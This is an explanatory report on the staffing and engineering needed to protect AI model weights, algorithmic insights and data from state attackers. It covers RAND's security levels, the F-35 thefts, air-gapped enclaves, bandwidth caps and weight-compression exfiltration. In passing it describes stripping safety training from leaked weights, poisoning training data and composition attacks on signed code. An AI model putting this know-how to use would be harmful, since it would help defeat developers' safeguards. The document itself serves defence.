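# The security workforce needed to protect AI model weights and data from state attackers

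## What has to be protected, and from whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems hold files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal or damage. The security workforce is everyone whose job is to stop them: engineers who build and run protected networks, investigators who look for intruders, guards, officers who check the backgrounds of staff, and testers who attack the company's own systems to find weak points first. Few people have done this work against the best-equipped states. It is an open question how many of them an AI developer would need, and whether a shortage of them is what limits its defences. Both depend on what the developer is guarding and who wants it.

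### Weights, insights, data and keys

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they combine nearly everything a developer has paid for, including computing, training data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have since overtaken both, but the argument depends only on the gap between training and running costs. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to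 infer it from the weights themselves.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's safeguards. The developer can monitor requests that pass through its servers and cut a customer off, but a copy on someone else's machines never uses those servers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever has the weights can train them further and undo the refusals. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, made both points in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described in a February 2024 talk how his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. A developer cannot recall a leaked file either. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models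 of its day had already leaked permanently.

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data at scale. They are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and the valuable ones are often small. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, is the sort of idea that could leak in casual conversation at a party.

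A thief who steals a weight file gets one working model, ready to use. A stolen insight can't be run, but an organisation with its own chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. The gains can be considerable, since better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief without chips, data and engineers gets much less out of an insight, but could still sell it to someone who has them.

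Training data is less of a target for theft, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators and so never had exclusive control of it. The greater worry is that an enemy might add something harmful to it. Cryptographic keys also need protection. Developers encrypt stored weights, and to someone who already has the encrypted file, the key is as valuable as the model. A key can be copied onto a scrap of paper, while moving terabytes of data out of a building takes time and leaves traces.

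All of these are among a developer's critical assets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of defence, adds a model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker could poison the inputs and use the outputs to imitate the model.

### Theft and sabotage

Security engineers divide their task into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and availability (it works when its owner needs it). Theft violates confidentiality, while sabotage can violate integrity or availability. An intruder might plant training data that gives a model a hidden flaw, or wreck a training run so that a rival falls behind. RAND's framework is about theft, and the 2024 study leaves integrity and availability outside its scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them only where they affect confidentiality,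 whereas Thiergart and colleagues want all three protected.

The security work depends on whether a developer is defending against theft, sabotage or both. A cap on how fast data can leave a protected room greatly hinders someone trying to steal a file of several terabytes, but it doesn't keep poisoned documents from coming in, so somebody has to screen for those. The goals can also conflict. At its highest level of defence, RAND would forbid staff to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical failure, accepting downtime to preserve secrecy. A staffing estimate that considers only theft is therefore likely to be too low for a developer that also fears sabotage.

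### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

State attacks range from routine phishing campaigns to operations that run for years. RAND graded attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation, and matched each grade to a security level (SL) meant to thwart it.

| Attacker grade | Comparable to | Time and budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching defence |
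|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider already has access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
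| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

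OC5, the top level, has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4. The assurance of protection in the right-hand column also weakens at this level, from "likely" to "plausibly", and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND set the levels using a fairly mechanical procedure and a good deal of judgement. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed the routes by which someone might reach the weights. The experts rated each route from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks, and adjusted the results through rounds of consultation.

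The table condenses expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top grades. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The OC5 figures are best read as a planning assumption about the worst case.

The market price of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, can overstate what an attack costs a state. A zero-day in a web browser might be priced at perhaps $500,000, but states keep a stock of these flaws and reuse them, so the money is often already spent and another operation costs little. States can also acquire zero-days in ways that no one else can. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to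 its own hackers.

The grade of operation a developer faces depends less on which state is attacking than on how highly that state prioritizes the developer. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. SL4 might be enough for a company that is a low priority. Ladish thinks it realistic that top states will make the leading AI companies a high priority, though nobody outside those states' intelligence services can check this.

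### The routes in

RAND identified 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen of them, in four categories, are what most people picture as hacking: running malicious code on the developer's machines, taking over legitimate accounts, breaking the access control system, or bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. Five more are specific to AI, including exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to reconstruct a model from its answers.

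Of the other 18, three involve eavesdropping, reading the signals that equipment gives off, or reaching machines that have no network connection. Seven are physical, ranging from getting past locks to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and the last five go through people: bribery, extortion, a planted job candidate, leverage over the organisation, or access that the organisation has approved.

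Nevo used simple arithmetic to explain why he worries about attacks that work through people. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees who can read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, but Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim even that much confidence.

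Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes for insights, bringing the list to 44. Most of the six are ways of watching, listening or getting people to talk, including surveillance inside and outside the building, looking over someone's shoulder, and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the highest-priority threat.

The variety of attack routes matters for staffing because strong defenses on one route do not make up for weak defenses on another. Eight of the original 38 routes are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company with an excellent record against criminals may never have hired anyone to work on those eight. An expert in network security cannot fill in for a background investigator, or for an engineer who knows how to stop radio signals from leaking out of a room.

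### The F-35 designs

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most state operations never become public. The theft of data on the F-35, the American stealth fighter, is one of the better documented exceptions. Ladish put the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property alone at more than $50 billion, and the US government had strong reasons to guard it.

In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told a Senate hearing that intruders had taken F-35 data. He did not identify them (Breaking Defense, 2013). David Alexander of Reuters reported in *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up* that Kendall was reasonably confident about the classified material but "not at all confident" about the unclassified material. Kendall thought the losses would let rivals develop their own stealth aircraft faster.

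Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, later admitted in court to his part in a conspiracy that involved Chinese military officers. SC Magazine reported that he emailed two partners in China from October 2008 to March 2014 with guidance on which people, companies and technologies to target. Su knew the industry and could tell the hackers what was worth stealing. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, they took about 630,000 Boeing files on the C-17 transport plane, along with data on the F-35 and F-22 fighters. Other people carried paper documents. The Conversation describes the 2014 arrest of a Chinese national who had documents on titanium, probably for the F-35.

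In July 2016 an intruder got into an Australian aerospace engineering firm of about 50 people and took about 30 gigabytes of restricted data, including material on the F-35. According to National Law Review, the firm was four levels down the chain of subcontractors. iTnews reported that an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, said in a presentation that the intruder had "full, unfettered access".

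Ladish says China broke into the less secure companies in the F-35 supply chain, worked its way from them to others, and built a copycat aircraft. The record supports this only in part. Boeing, one of the victims in the Su Bin case, is among the largest companies in the industry. Officials named no culprit for the Australian breach, though the agency believed that a state or a similarly capable group was behind it. How much secret material China obtained is also disputed. In 2015 *Der Spiegel* published documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden about Chinese thefts, and the F-35 programme office replied that they showed only the loss of non-classified data (The Washington Times, 2015). There is solid evidence of a persistent effort, directed at one industry for more than five years, that succeeded where security was weaker.

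The comparison with AI is imperfect. Knowledge of the F-35 was scattered across many firms, as algorithmic insights are across many laptops, but a developer can keep its weights in a few places, which makes them easier to protect. However, a stolen weight file already works, while a country that steals drawings of an aircraft still has to build it.

### Security capacity

The Australian firm's network was "supported by one IT person" when the intruder arrived, according to the official quoted by Defence Connect. The Signals Directorate learned of the breach only in November, four months later, from a partner organisation. The firm lacked security capacity, which means qualified people an organisation can assign to defence, with the tools and authority to act. An analyst needs logs to find an intruder, and may then be unable to shut the system down if a product manager can overrule the decision.

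RAND sets specific requirements for the security team's capacity at the first four security levels. SL1 requires a basic ability to respond to incidents, and SL2 requires qualified staff on call at all times. SL3 adds experience with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay hidden for months or years, and staff who have worked on security at leading organisations. At SL4, the team must be able to discover zero-day vulnerabilities itself and have the authority to refuse when other parts of the company want to weaken security. SL5 builds on all of these requirements. RAND's overview of the levels doesn't specify how many people the team needs.

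## Why defence at this level may take many people

A leading AI developer can pay for a large security team, but a lack of people will still leave it exposed if four premises are true. First, the most capable states will give the developer's critical assets high priority. Second, many routes lead to those assets, and defenders have to cover every one. Third, covering them takes skilled work that continues after engineers have built the system. Fourth, few people can do that work, and training more of them is slow.

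Staff are the bottleneck only if adding more of them would reduce exposure more than increasing any other input, given the current supply of each. A company could be short of security engineers and still gain more from a better chip, a change in employment law, or a chief executive who takes the threat seriously.

### A search that failed

Zabel and Muehlhauser made an early version of the argument in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019). GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, which both worked on at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill, and thought only experienced security teams could hold them off.

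Zabel and Muehlhauser also had first-hand experience of how hard security experts were to hire. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for one full-time expert to help the groups it funded, and it still hadn't found one when they wrote. Senior people in the field told them it was a "seller's market", where the best candidates could choose among jobs running large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for such experts in work on catastrophic risks at 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI. They thought demand would probably pass 25 within ten years, and that more than 75 was at least plausible.

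One failed search is weak evidence, and this employer was unusual. By its own staff's account, the job carried little prestige, matched no standard profile, and came from an organisation that knew little about the field and was cautious about whom it trusted. In a comment on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, a reader who had hired security consultants said it had been no harder than other hiring. The reply was that the job required someone who could think through new kinds of threat, plausibly including targeted attacks by states. If there is a shortage, it is of people who can do that, and general counts of security workers don't measure it.

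Ladish and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, wrote a post in 2022 about protecting AI companies from states. Ladish recalled in his 2024 talk that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team at the time. Two years later the team had a few dozen members and expected to double soon. One company was approaching the number that Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought plausible for the whole field by 2029. The comparison is rough, because they were counting specialists motivated by catastrophic risk, but demand seems to have grown faster than they expected. The growth also counts against the argument, since a determined employer found dozens of people in two years, though Ladish didn't say how many of them had ever faced a state attacker.

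### How well the premises hold up

The main reason to expect top-priority attacks is how much a thief would save. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a leading training run costs nearly $1 billion and needs chips that US export controls aim to keep from China and Russia, so stealing a finished model could be more attractive than building one. To catch up with the leading companies, a thief would have to steal their newest internal model rather than wait months for its release. Thiergart and colleagues expect this incentive to grow as companies use their models to automate AI research, because a model's value would then come more from work inside the company than from serving customers.

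All of this concerns motive. Ladish said he expected that theft had already happened, but gave no example. The premise is plausible for a handful of leading companies but weaker for the rest, because even the most capable states can mount only a few operations at the highest grade.

The number of routes is easier to establish. RAND identified 38 routes to the weights. In his talk, Ladish listed the many systems they run through: developers' laptops, with their browsers, email and chat; computers that collect and process training data; the training systems; the code repository; and the services that customers use. All of these depend on outside software libraries, which have their own developers and servers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the largest codebases at leading AI companies contain up to billions of lines.

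Defenders also need backups in case a defence fails. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and testers have to attack each layer as if all the others had already failed. The work therefore grows with the number of layers as well as the number of attack routes.

Much of the security work is ongoing. At SL3, RAND would have staff sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month, install critical updates on personal devices within two days, and screen everyone with access to the weights every six months. At SL4, someone must also investigate any communication with the weights' storage that doesn't fit a known pattern. In RAND's detailed benchmarks, the SL3 security team has two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger. The SL4 team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with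 hands-on experience of capable state attackers.

Changing technology adds to the work. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that new chips and computing clusters kept arriving, so what was true a month earlier "has completely changed". Some of the recurring work, such as an hourly sweep, needs only a reliable guard, but finding an unknown flaw in a network card takes one of the best researchers in the field. The argument that defence may take many people is strongest for such researchers.

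Clinton said "There are no AI security experts", and he looked for the best security engineers who were willing to learn. Zabel and Muehlhauser had suggested training in a top team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. Few other employers face state attackers often enough to teach the work. After a brief investigation at Zabel and Muehlhauser's old employer, now called Coefficient Giving, Chaver wrote in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that more people should work on several neglected problems, including protecting models against theft and tampering.

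Rich companies remain exposed. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3, which is enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A shortage of defenders is one of several possible explanations for this exposure.

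### Weak incentives and racing

Ladish mostly blamed incentives. He thought that companies had enough reason to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he admitted this guess was not well calibrated. A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that didn't.

An essay in IFP's series *The Launch Sequence* adds that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't change in peacetime. The company may not even lose its reputation. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a breach, in which case it harms national security but not the company.

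Brundage sees delay as the main drawback of security. Restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to help improve the model, and dividing up knowledge within a company leaves fewer people looking at each research problem. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers enough that they left for a rival, would be untenable. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow safety research along with everything else.

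Companies' published plans fit this explanation. When IFP reviewed them, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. AI Lab Watch, which follows companies' safety policies, interpreted the plans more generously, as aiming for SL3 to SL4 for powerful AI, but still called that very inadequate.

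If a company spends $3 billion a year and a third of that goes on security, the security bill is $1 billion. A hundred specialists, the size of RAND's SL4 team, would cost $100 million at $1 million each, or a tenth of that bill. SL5 would need more people than SL4, but if Ladish is anywhere near right, most of the money would still go on buildings, equipment and slower work. A company that won't pay for those things has little reason to hire the people to run them.

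A shortage of people should leave well-paid posts open for months, whereas weak incentives should leave companies with few vacancies and modest plans. The published policies support the incentives explanation, while Clinton's complaint about a shortage of qualified engineers supports the other. Both could be right at different security levels. A company with enough incentive to aim for SL3 can struggle to hire for it, yet never open the posts that SL5 would require.

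### Hardware, law and executive priority

Some defences depend on equipment that doesn't exist yet. SecurityWeek's account of the RAND study mentions hardware that would keep weights encrypted while the model runs, and says the necessary measures could take five years. Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI companies have to approach chip makers before a chip's basic design is settled. Hiring more guards or analysts at an AI company won't shorten a chip maker's design cycle. IFP judged that if national security came to depend on AI systems tomorrow, the United States would be years away from being able to protect them against hostile states.

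Hiring laws restrict what companies can screen candidates for, as Ladish noted. Employing more background investigators would not remove those restrictions. Brundage considers government clearances for all staff unworkable because so many essential employees are not citizens. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

More staff can even increase the risk from insiders. If each person who can read the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking them, doubling the number of such people from 50 to 100 raises the chance of at least one leak from about 64 per cent to about 87 per cent. A security team can avoid this only if most of its new members never get access to the weights.

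The attitude of company leaders also matters. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups". This wasn't equally true of every company. VentureBeat reported that at Anthropic in 2023, Clinton was one of only three senior leaders who reported directly to the chief executive, and that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file of weights.

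Even a committed security chief meets resistance. Brundage says employees get annoyed at fairly standard requests, such as using a company phone. This is why RAND wants the SL4 team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises. A chief executive can grant that power without hiring anyone. If the team lacks it, new recruits may find many problems they aren't allowed to fix.

### A small core

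The staffing argument also assumes that the developer has to defend everything about equally well. If it instead kept the weights on a few machines that run very little software and accept only simple requests, most of the machinery on Ladish's list would have no direct path to the weights, and the number of defenders might fall sharply. RAND chose to study weights partly because most people who use a model never need to read the weights file. Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around weight enclaves that run only minimal, approved software.

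A simple device can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves a server, and if the limit is built into the cable, it works even when no analyst is on duty. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte file. RAND advises planning as if the file were at least ten times smaller, since a thief could copy the weights at lower precision or take only part of them. Extracting a file one-tenth the size would still take about 28 years.

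Brundage has made the fullest case for this approach. He half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would severely damage research. He agrees that no company can protect everything. But weights are huge files that few people need to access, and he thinks good design could make stealing them more like breaking into a deep vault than like ordinary hacking. He hasn't yet seen an argument that this is impossible.

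One of his precedents is the certificate authorities, the organisations whose secret keys underpin secure connections on the internet. Billions of people rely on these keys, and a stolen one could be worth billions of dollars, yet the organisations routinely keep them safe. This supports the idea of a small core, but a key is tiny and does one simple job, while a model's weights are spread over many chips and in constant use. RAND recommends developing sealed devices for AI similar to those that protect such keys, but it knew of none in existence and listed many open questions about how they would work.

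Brundage's other precedent is nuclear weapons, which states have kept both secure and ready for use. He says this took billions of dollars and "hundreds of thousands of person-years", so while the precedent is evidence that very strong security is possible, it gives little reason to think a small staff could provide it.

The proposed vault for AI model weights would need many people. Several would have to approve any transfer of the weights, others would watch everyone who comes near the chips, guards would protect the building, and well-funded testers would keep trying to break in. Building the vault would also take a lot of skill. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software, so the company would have to secure them or write its own. Many tools that researchers use to debug models or study their inner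 workings read the weights directly and would need replacing. Protecting a small core would probably take fewer people than protecting a sprawling network, but a larger share of them would have to be experts.

Brundage thinks governments and philanthropists could lower that burden by paying for shared work, such as well-documented designs that let employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. One team's work could then improve security at many companies.

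These measures do little to protect algorithmic insights. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much. He accepts this because governments can more easily control the computing hardware that insights depend on, and because who has the most capable weights matters most in the end. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less willing to give up on protecting insights. They doubt that a company can rely on guarding a few of its most valuable assets, and recommend dividing information, staff and systems into compartments, which restricts far more of its daily work. The case for a small security team is therefore much stronger for a developer that wants to protect only its weights.

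### If qualified staff doubled tomorrow

One way to judge whether staffing is the main constraint on a company's security is to ask which exposures would shrink within a year if its qualified security staff doubled overnight. This assumes there are funded positions for all of them, and that the company's hardware, legal powers and leadership stay the same. Nobody has run this experiment, so the answers below are reasoned guesses.

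| Exposure | After a year with twice the staff | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated software, forgotten copies of the weights, accounts with too much access | Shrinks a lot | Permission to interrupt other teams' work |
| Intruders whom nobody notices | Shrinks a lot | Good logs |
| Gaps in guarding and searches | Shrinks a lot | Little |
| Flaws in outside software | Shrinks somewhat | Years of rewriting |
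| Bribed, coerced or planted employees | Shrinks somewhat, through closer monitoring | Wider legal powers or government help with vetting |
| Insights that leak in conversation | Shrinks a little | Compartments that slow research |
| Physical attacks on the chips | Hardly changes | New chip designs |
| Well-hidden poison in training data | Hardly changes | Advances in detection research |
| Anything the company won't slow down to fix | Doesn't change | Different incentives or leaders |

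A company near SL3 probably has many weaknesses of the kinds at the top of the table, and a shortage of staff may well be its bottleneck. A company trying to reach SL5 will run into the kinds at the bottom, where extra staff achieve little until something else changes.

Removing the other limits would still leave work for people to do. If secure chips became available, someone would have to rewrite the company's software to use them, and if the law allowed deeper background checks, someone would have to carry them out. A company that had waited for the chips or the law before hiring would then be held up by a lack of staff.

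A one-year test also undervalues some hires. AI Lab Watch argues that a company can't start operating at SL5 as soon as it needs to. Engineers who start working with chip makers and architects now might close no gaps within a year, but without them the company could still be unable to protect its weights in five years.

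## Building the protected network and hardware

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began in March 2025, has the most detailed public plan for work that has to start years early. It aims to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. A small core team leads about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

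Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard in March 2026. It covers only measures with long lead times, and a company would also need most of the US government's existing controls for high-security systems. The online edition, which they updated on 4 June 2026, contains 43 controls and is still a first draft. The Task Force's *Open Questions* page lists the same unsolved problems as the March text.

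The leading companies are still far from SL5. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a December 2026 *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Taskforce, expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 if nothing changes (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

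The table lists the engineering steps in order. The draft sets requirements without naming professions, so those in the second column are inferred from the tasks.

| Step | Specialists | What has to start years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network off from outside | Network architects, system administrators | Deciding which work can do without the internet |
| Put the weights in enclaves | Infrastructure and machine-learning engineers | Rebuilding training and research tools for isolated machines |
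| Allow only tested, signed code there | Software security engineers, code reviewers, accelerator programmers | Cutting the software down to what staff can review |
| Cap outgoing data | Hardware engineers, intrusion analysts | Redesigning work so that little needs to leave |
| Encrypt links between sites | Cryptographic engineers, key custodians | Planning sites and guarded cable routes |
| Specify chip security | Chip architects, firmware engineers, hardware testers | Negotiating with chip makers before they settle a design |
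| Screen suppliers and data | Supply-chain investigators, hardware inspectors, machine-learning researchers | Supplier contracts and research on detecting poisoned data |
| Build shielded rooms | Architects, radio-frequency engineers, guards | Choosing sites and designing the buildings |

### Cutting the network off

Under the draft, a company trains its protected models and uses them internally on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connections. Intruders therefore can't probe its machines remotely. Without the air gap, all the network's other defences would have to withstand attacks from anyone with an internet connection.

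A network like this can't serve customers. Thiergart (2025), in her May talk *Security*, said it was an open research problem whether a company at SL5 could keep answering requests at all. Losing customers would matter less to a company close to automating its own research, the case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. A company that depends on sales would presumably have to sell weaker models from a less protected network.

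The air gap removes most of the work of guarding an internet connection, but software updates, research papers, training data and replacement parts then have to come in through a checkpoint that staff must run every day. If the checkpoint is slow, researchers will be tempted to bypass it.

### Enclaves and signed code

Weight enclaves form a second boundary inside the isolated network. Only work that has to read the weights happens there: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). Everyone else sends requests to the model through a narrow interface. Without this boundary, a flaw in any researcher's tool on the wider network could give an attacker direct access to the weights.

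Machines in an enclave run only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has altered it since. The rule also covers code on accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations, including the small routines that make up each calculation. Without this rule, a software library that an attacker had tampered with could run on the machines that hold the weights.

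Signatures don't stop an attacker who controls the host computer from running several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and they know of no current commercial chip with a mechanism to prevent it. They think two methods are promising. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's built-in software checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Engineers could instead fuse many operations into one fixed block and verify that the block can't leak anything. A company can do that without help from the chip maker, but its engineers have to write and check more complicated code. It is still unclear whether either method is practical for training or interpretability.

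These measures slow researchers down. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in enclaves, so researchers can't run a line of code, look at the result and then write the next, which is a natural way to explore a model's internals. Each variation has to be tested and signed before it runs. Skilled reviewers have to do that testing for as long as the enclave operates, and their workload grows with every change researchers request. The draft reduces the delay and the workload somewhat by letting experiments, including those that AI models design and write themselves, run in confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review.

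### Capping what can leave

A bandwidth cap makes stealing model weights take longer. A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours, within a single shift. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method is attractive because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. This covers only the network, so guards still have to stop people from walking out with a drive.

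The 93-day estimate applies if the thief sends the file at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. That would cut the transfer time to between 22 hours and six days. They measured performance after restoration only on small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but saw signs that larger models compress even better. RAND had advised planning for a file at least ten times smaller, and that minimum now looks too low.

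Slowing a theft also helps only if defenders are looking for it. Brown and colleagues use a model in which defenders have the same chance, *p*, of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1 per cent for an attacker who takes care to stay hidden. The table compares this with a much more alert team that has a 5 per cent chance each day. The last row uses RAND's example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour.

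| Cap and file | Time to leave | Thief's chance if *p* is 5% | Thief's chance if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second, full terabyte | 93 days | Under 1% | 91% |
| 1 megabit per second, compressed 16 times | 6 days | 74% | 99% |
| 1 megabit per second, compressed 100 times | 22 hours | 95% | Over 99% |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, compressed 100 times | 2.9 years | Practically zero | 35% |

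A cap of 1 megabit per second protects very little without good analysts, and not much even with them if the file is well compressed. Only a far tighter cap reduces the reliance on analysts. A model that took 2.9 years to steal would also be badly out of date.

A cap of 400 kilobytes an hour lets the entire enclave send only about 18 words of plain text per second. That is enough for a few people but not for a company running thousands of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less. Systems that need a lot of data can move inside the enclave. Staff can strip the model's reasoning from its answers or send only combined results. The strongest model can write only the outline of an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave then carry out.

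Compression can also help defenders, because text shrinks more easily than weights. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any information, and to about 3 per cent by first asking the model to rewrite its answer more briefly. In their most extreme scheme, the strong model sends out only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model. After ten answers, the weaker model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the easier problems and 7 to 38 per cent of the harder ones, counting only problems that it had originally got wrong and a stronger model had got right. Most of that improvement probably didn't come from the strong model, since the weaker one did about as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions. Rewriting and compressing answers looks more useful for now.

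*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes another easy-to-implement restriction, under which a server may send a message only in reply to an incoming one. A thief then needs an outside accomplice to make the requests, and the company can look for that person among its users.

No usable cap on outbound data protects algorithmic insights, which Thiergart pointed out can be a couple of lines of code. At least one company already limits outbound bandwidth to protect weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 measures aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers.

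### Links between sites

At the cap of 1 megabit per second, the company's own engineers, like a thief, would need 93 days to send a terabyte to another site. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose moving large transfers on encrypted drives, which people have to carry, guard and log.

Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. This seriously limits a company that wants to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange updates over fast links throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training infeasible. They offer one admittedly speculative workaround, in which each site runs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and couriers exchange the updates once a day.

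The rest of the isolated network can span several sites, including city offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so someone who taps the line and finds a flaw in one device still has to get through the other to read the traffic. The US National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two". Enclave traffic that leaves the protected rooms must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when encrypted.

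This step adds ongoing work, because two sets of devices need updates and someone has to manage the keys and answer the conduit alarms. The devices also fail closed, meaning the link goes down when one breaks, and the draft leaves open how to provide a backup. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any of this would keep a determined state out of a long-distance connection. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device, but only the government and its contractors can get one.

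### Security features in the chips

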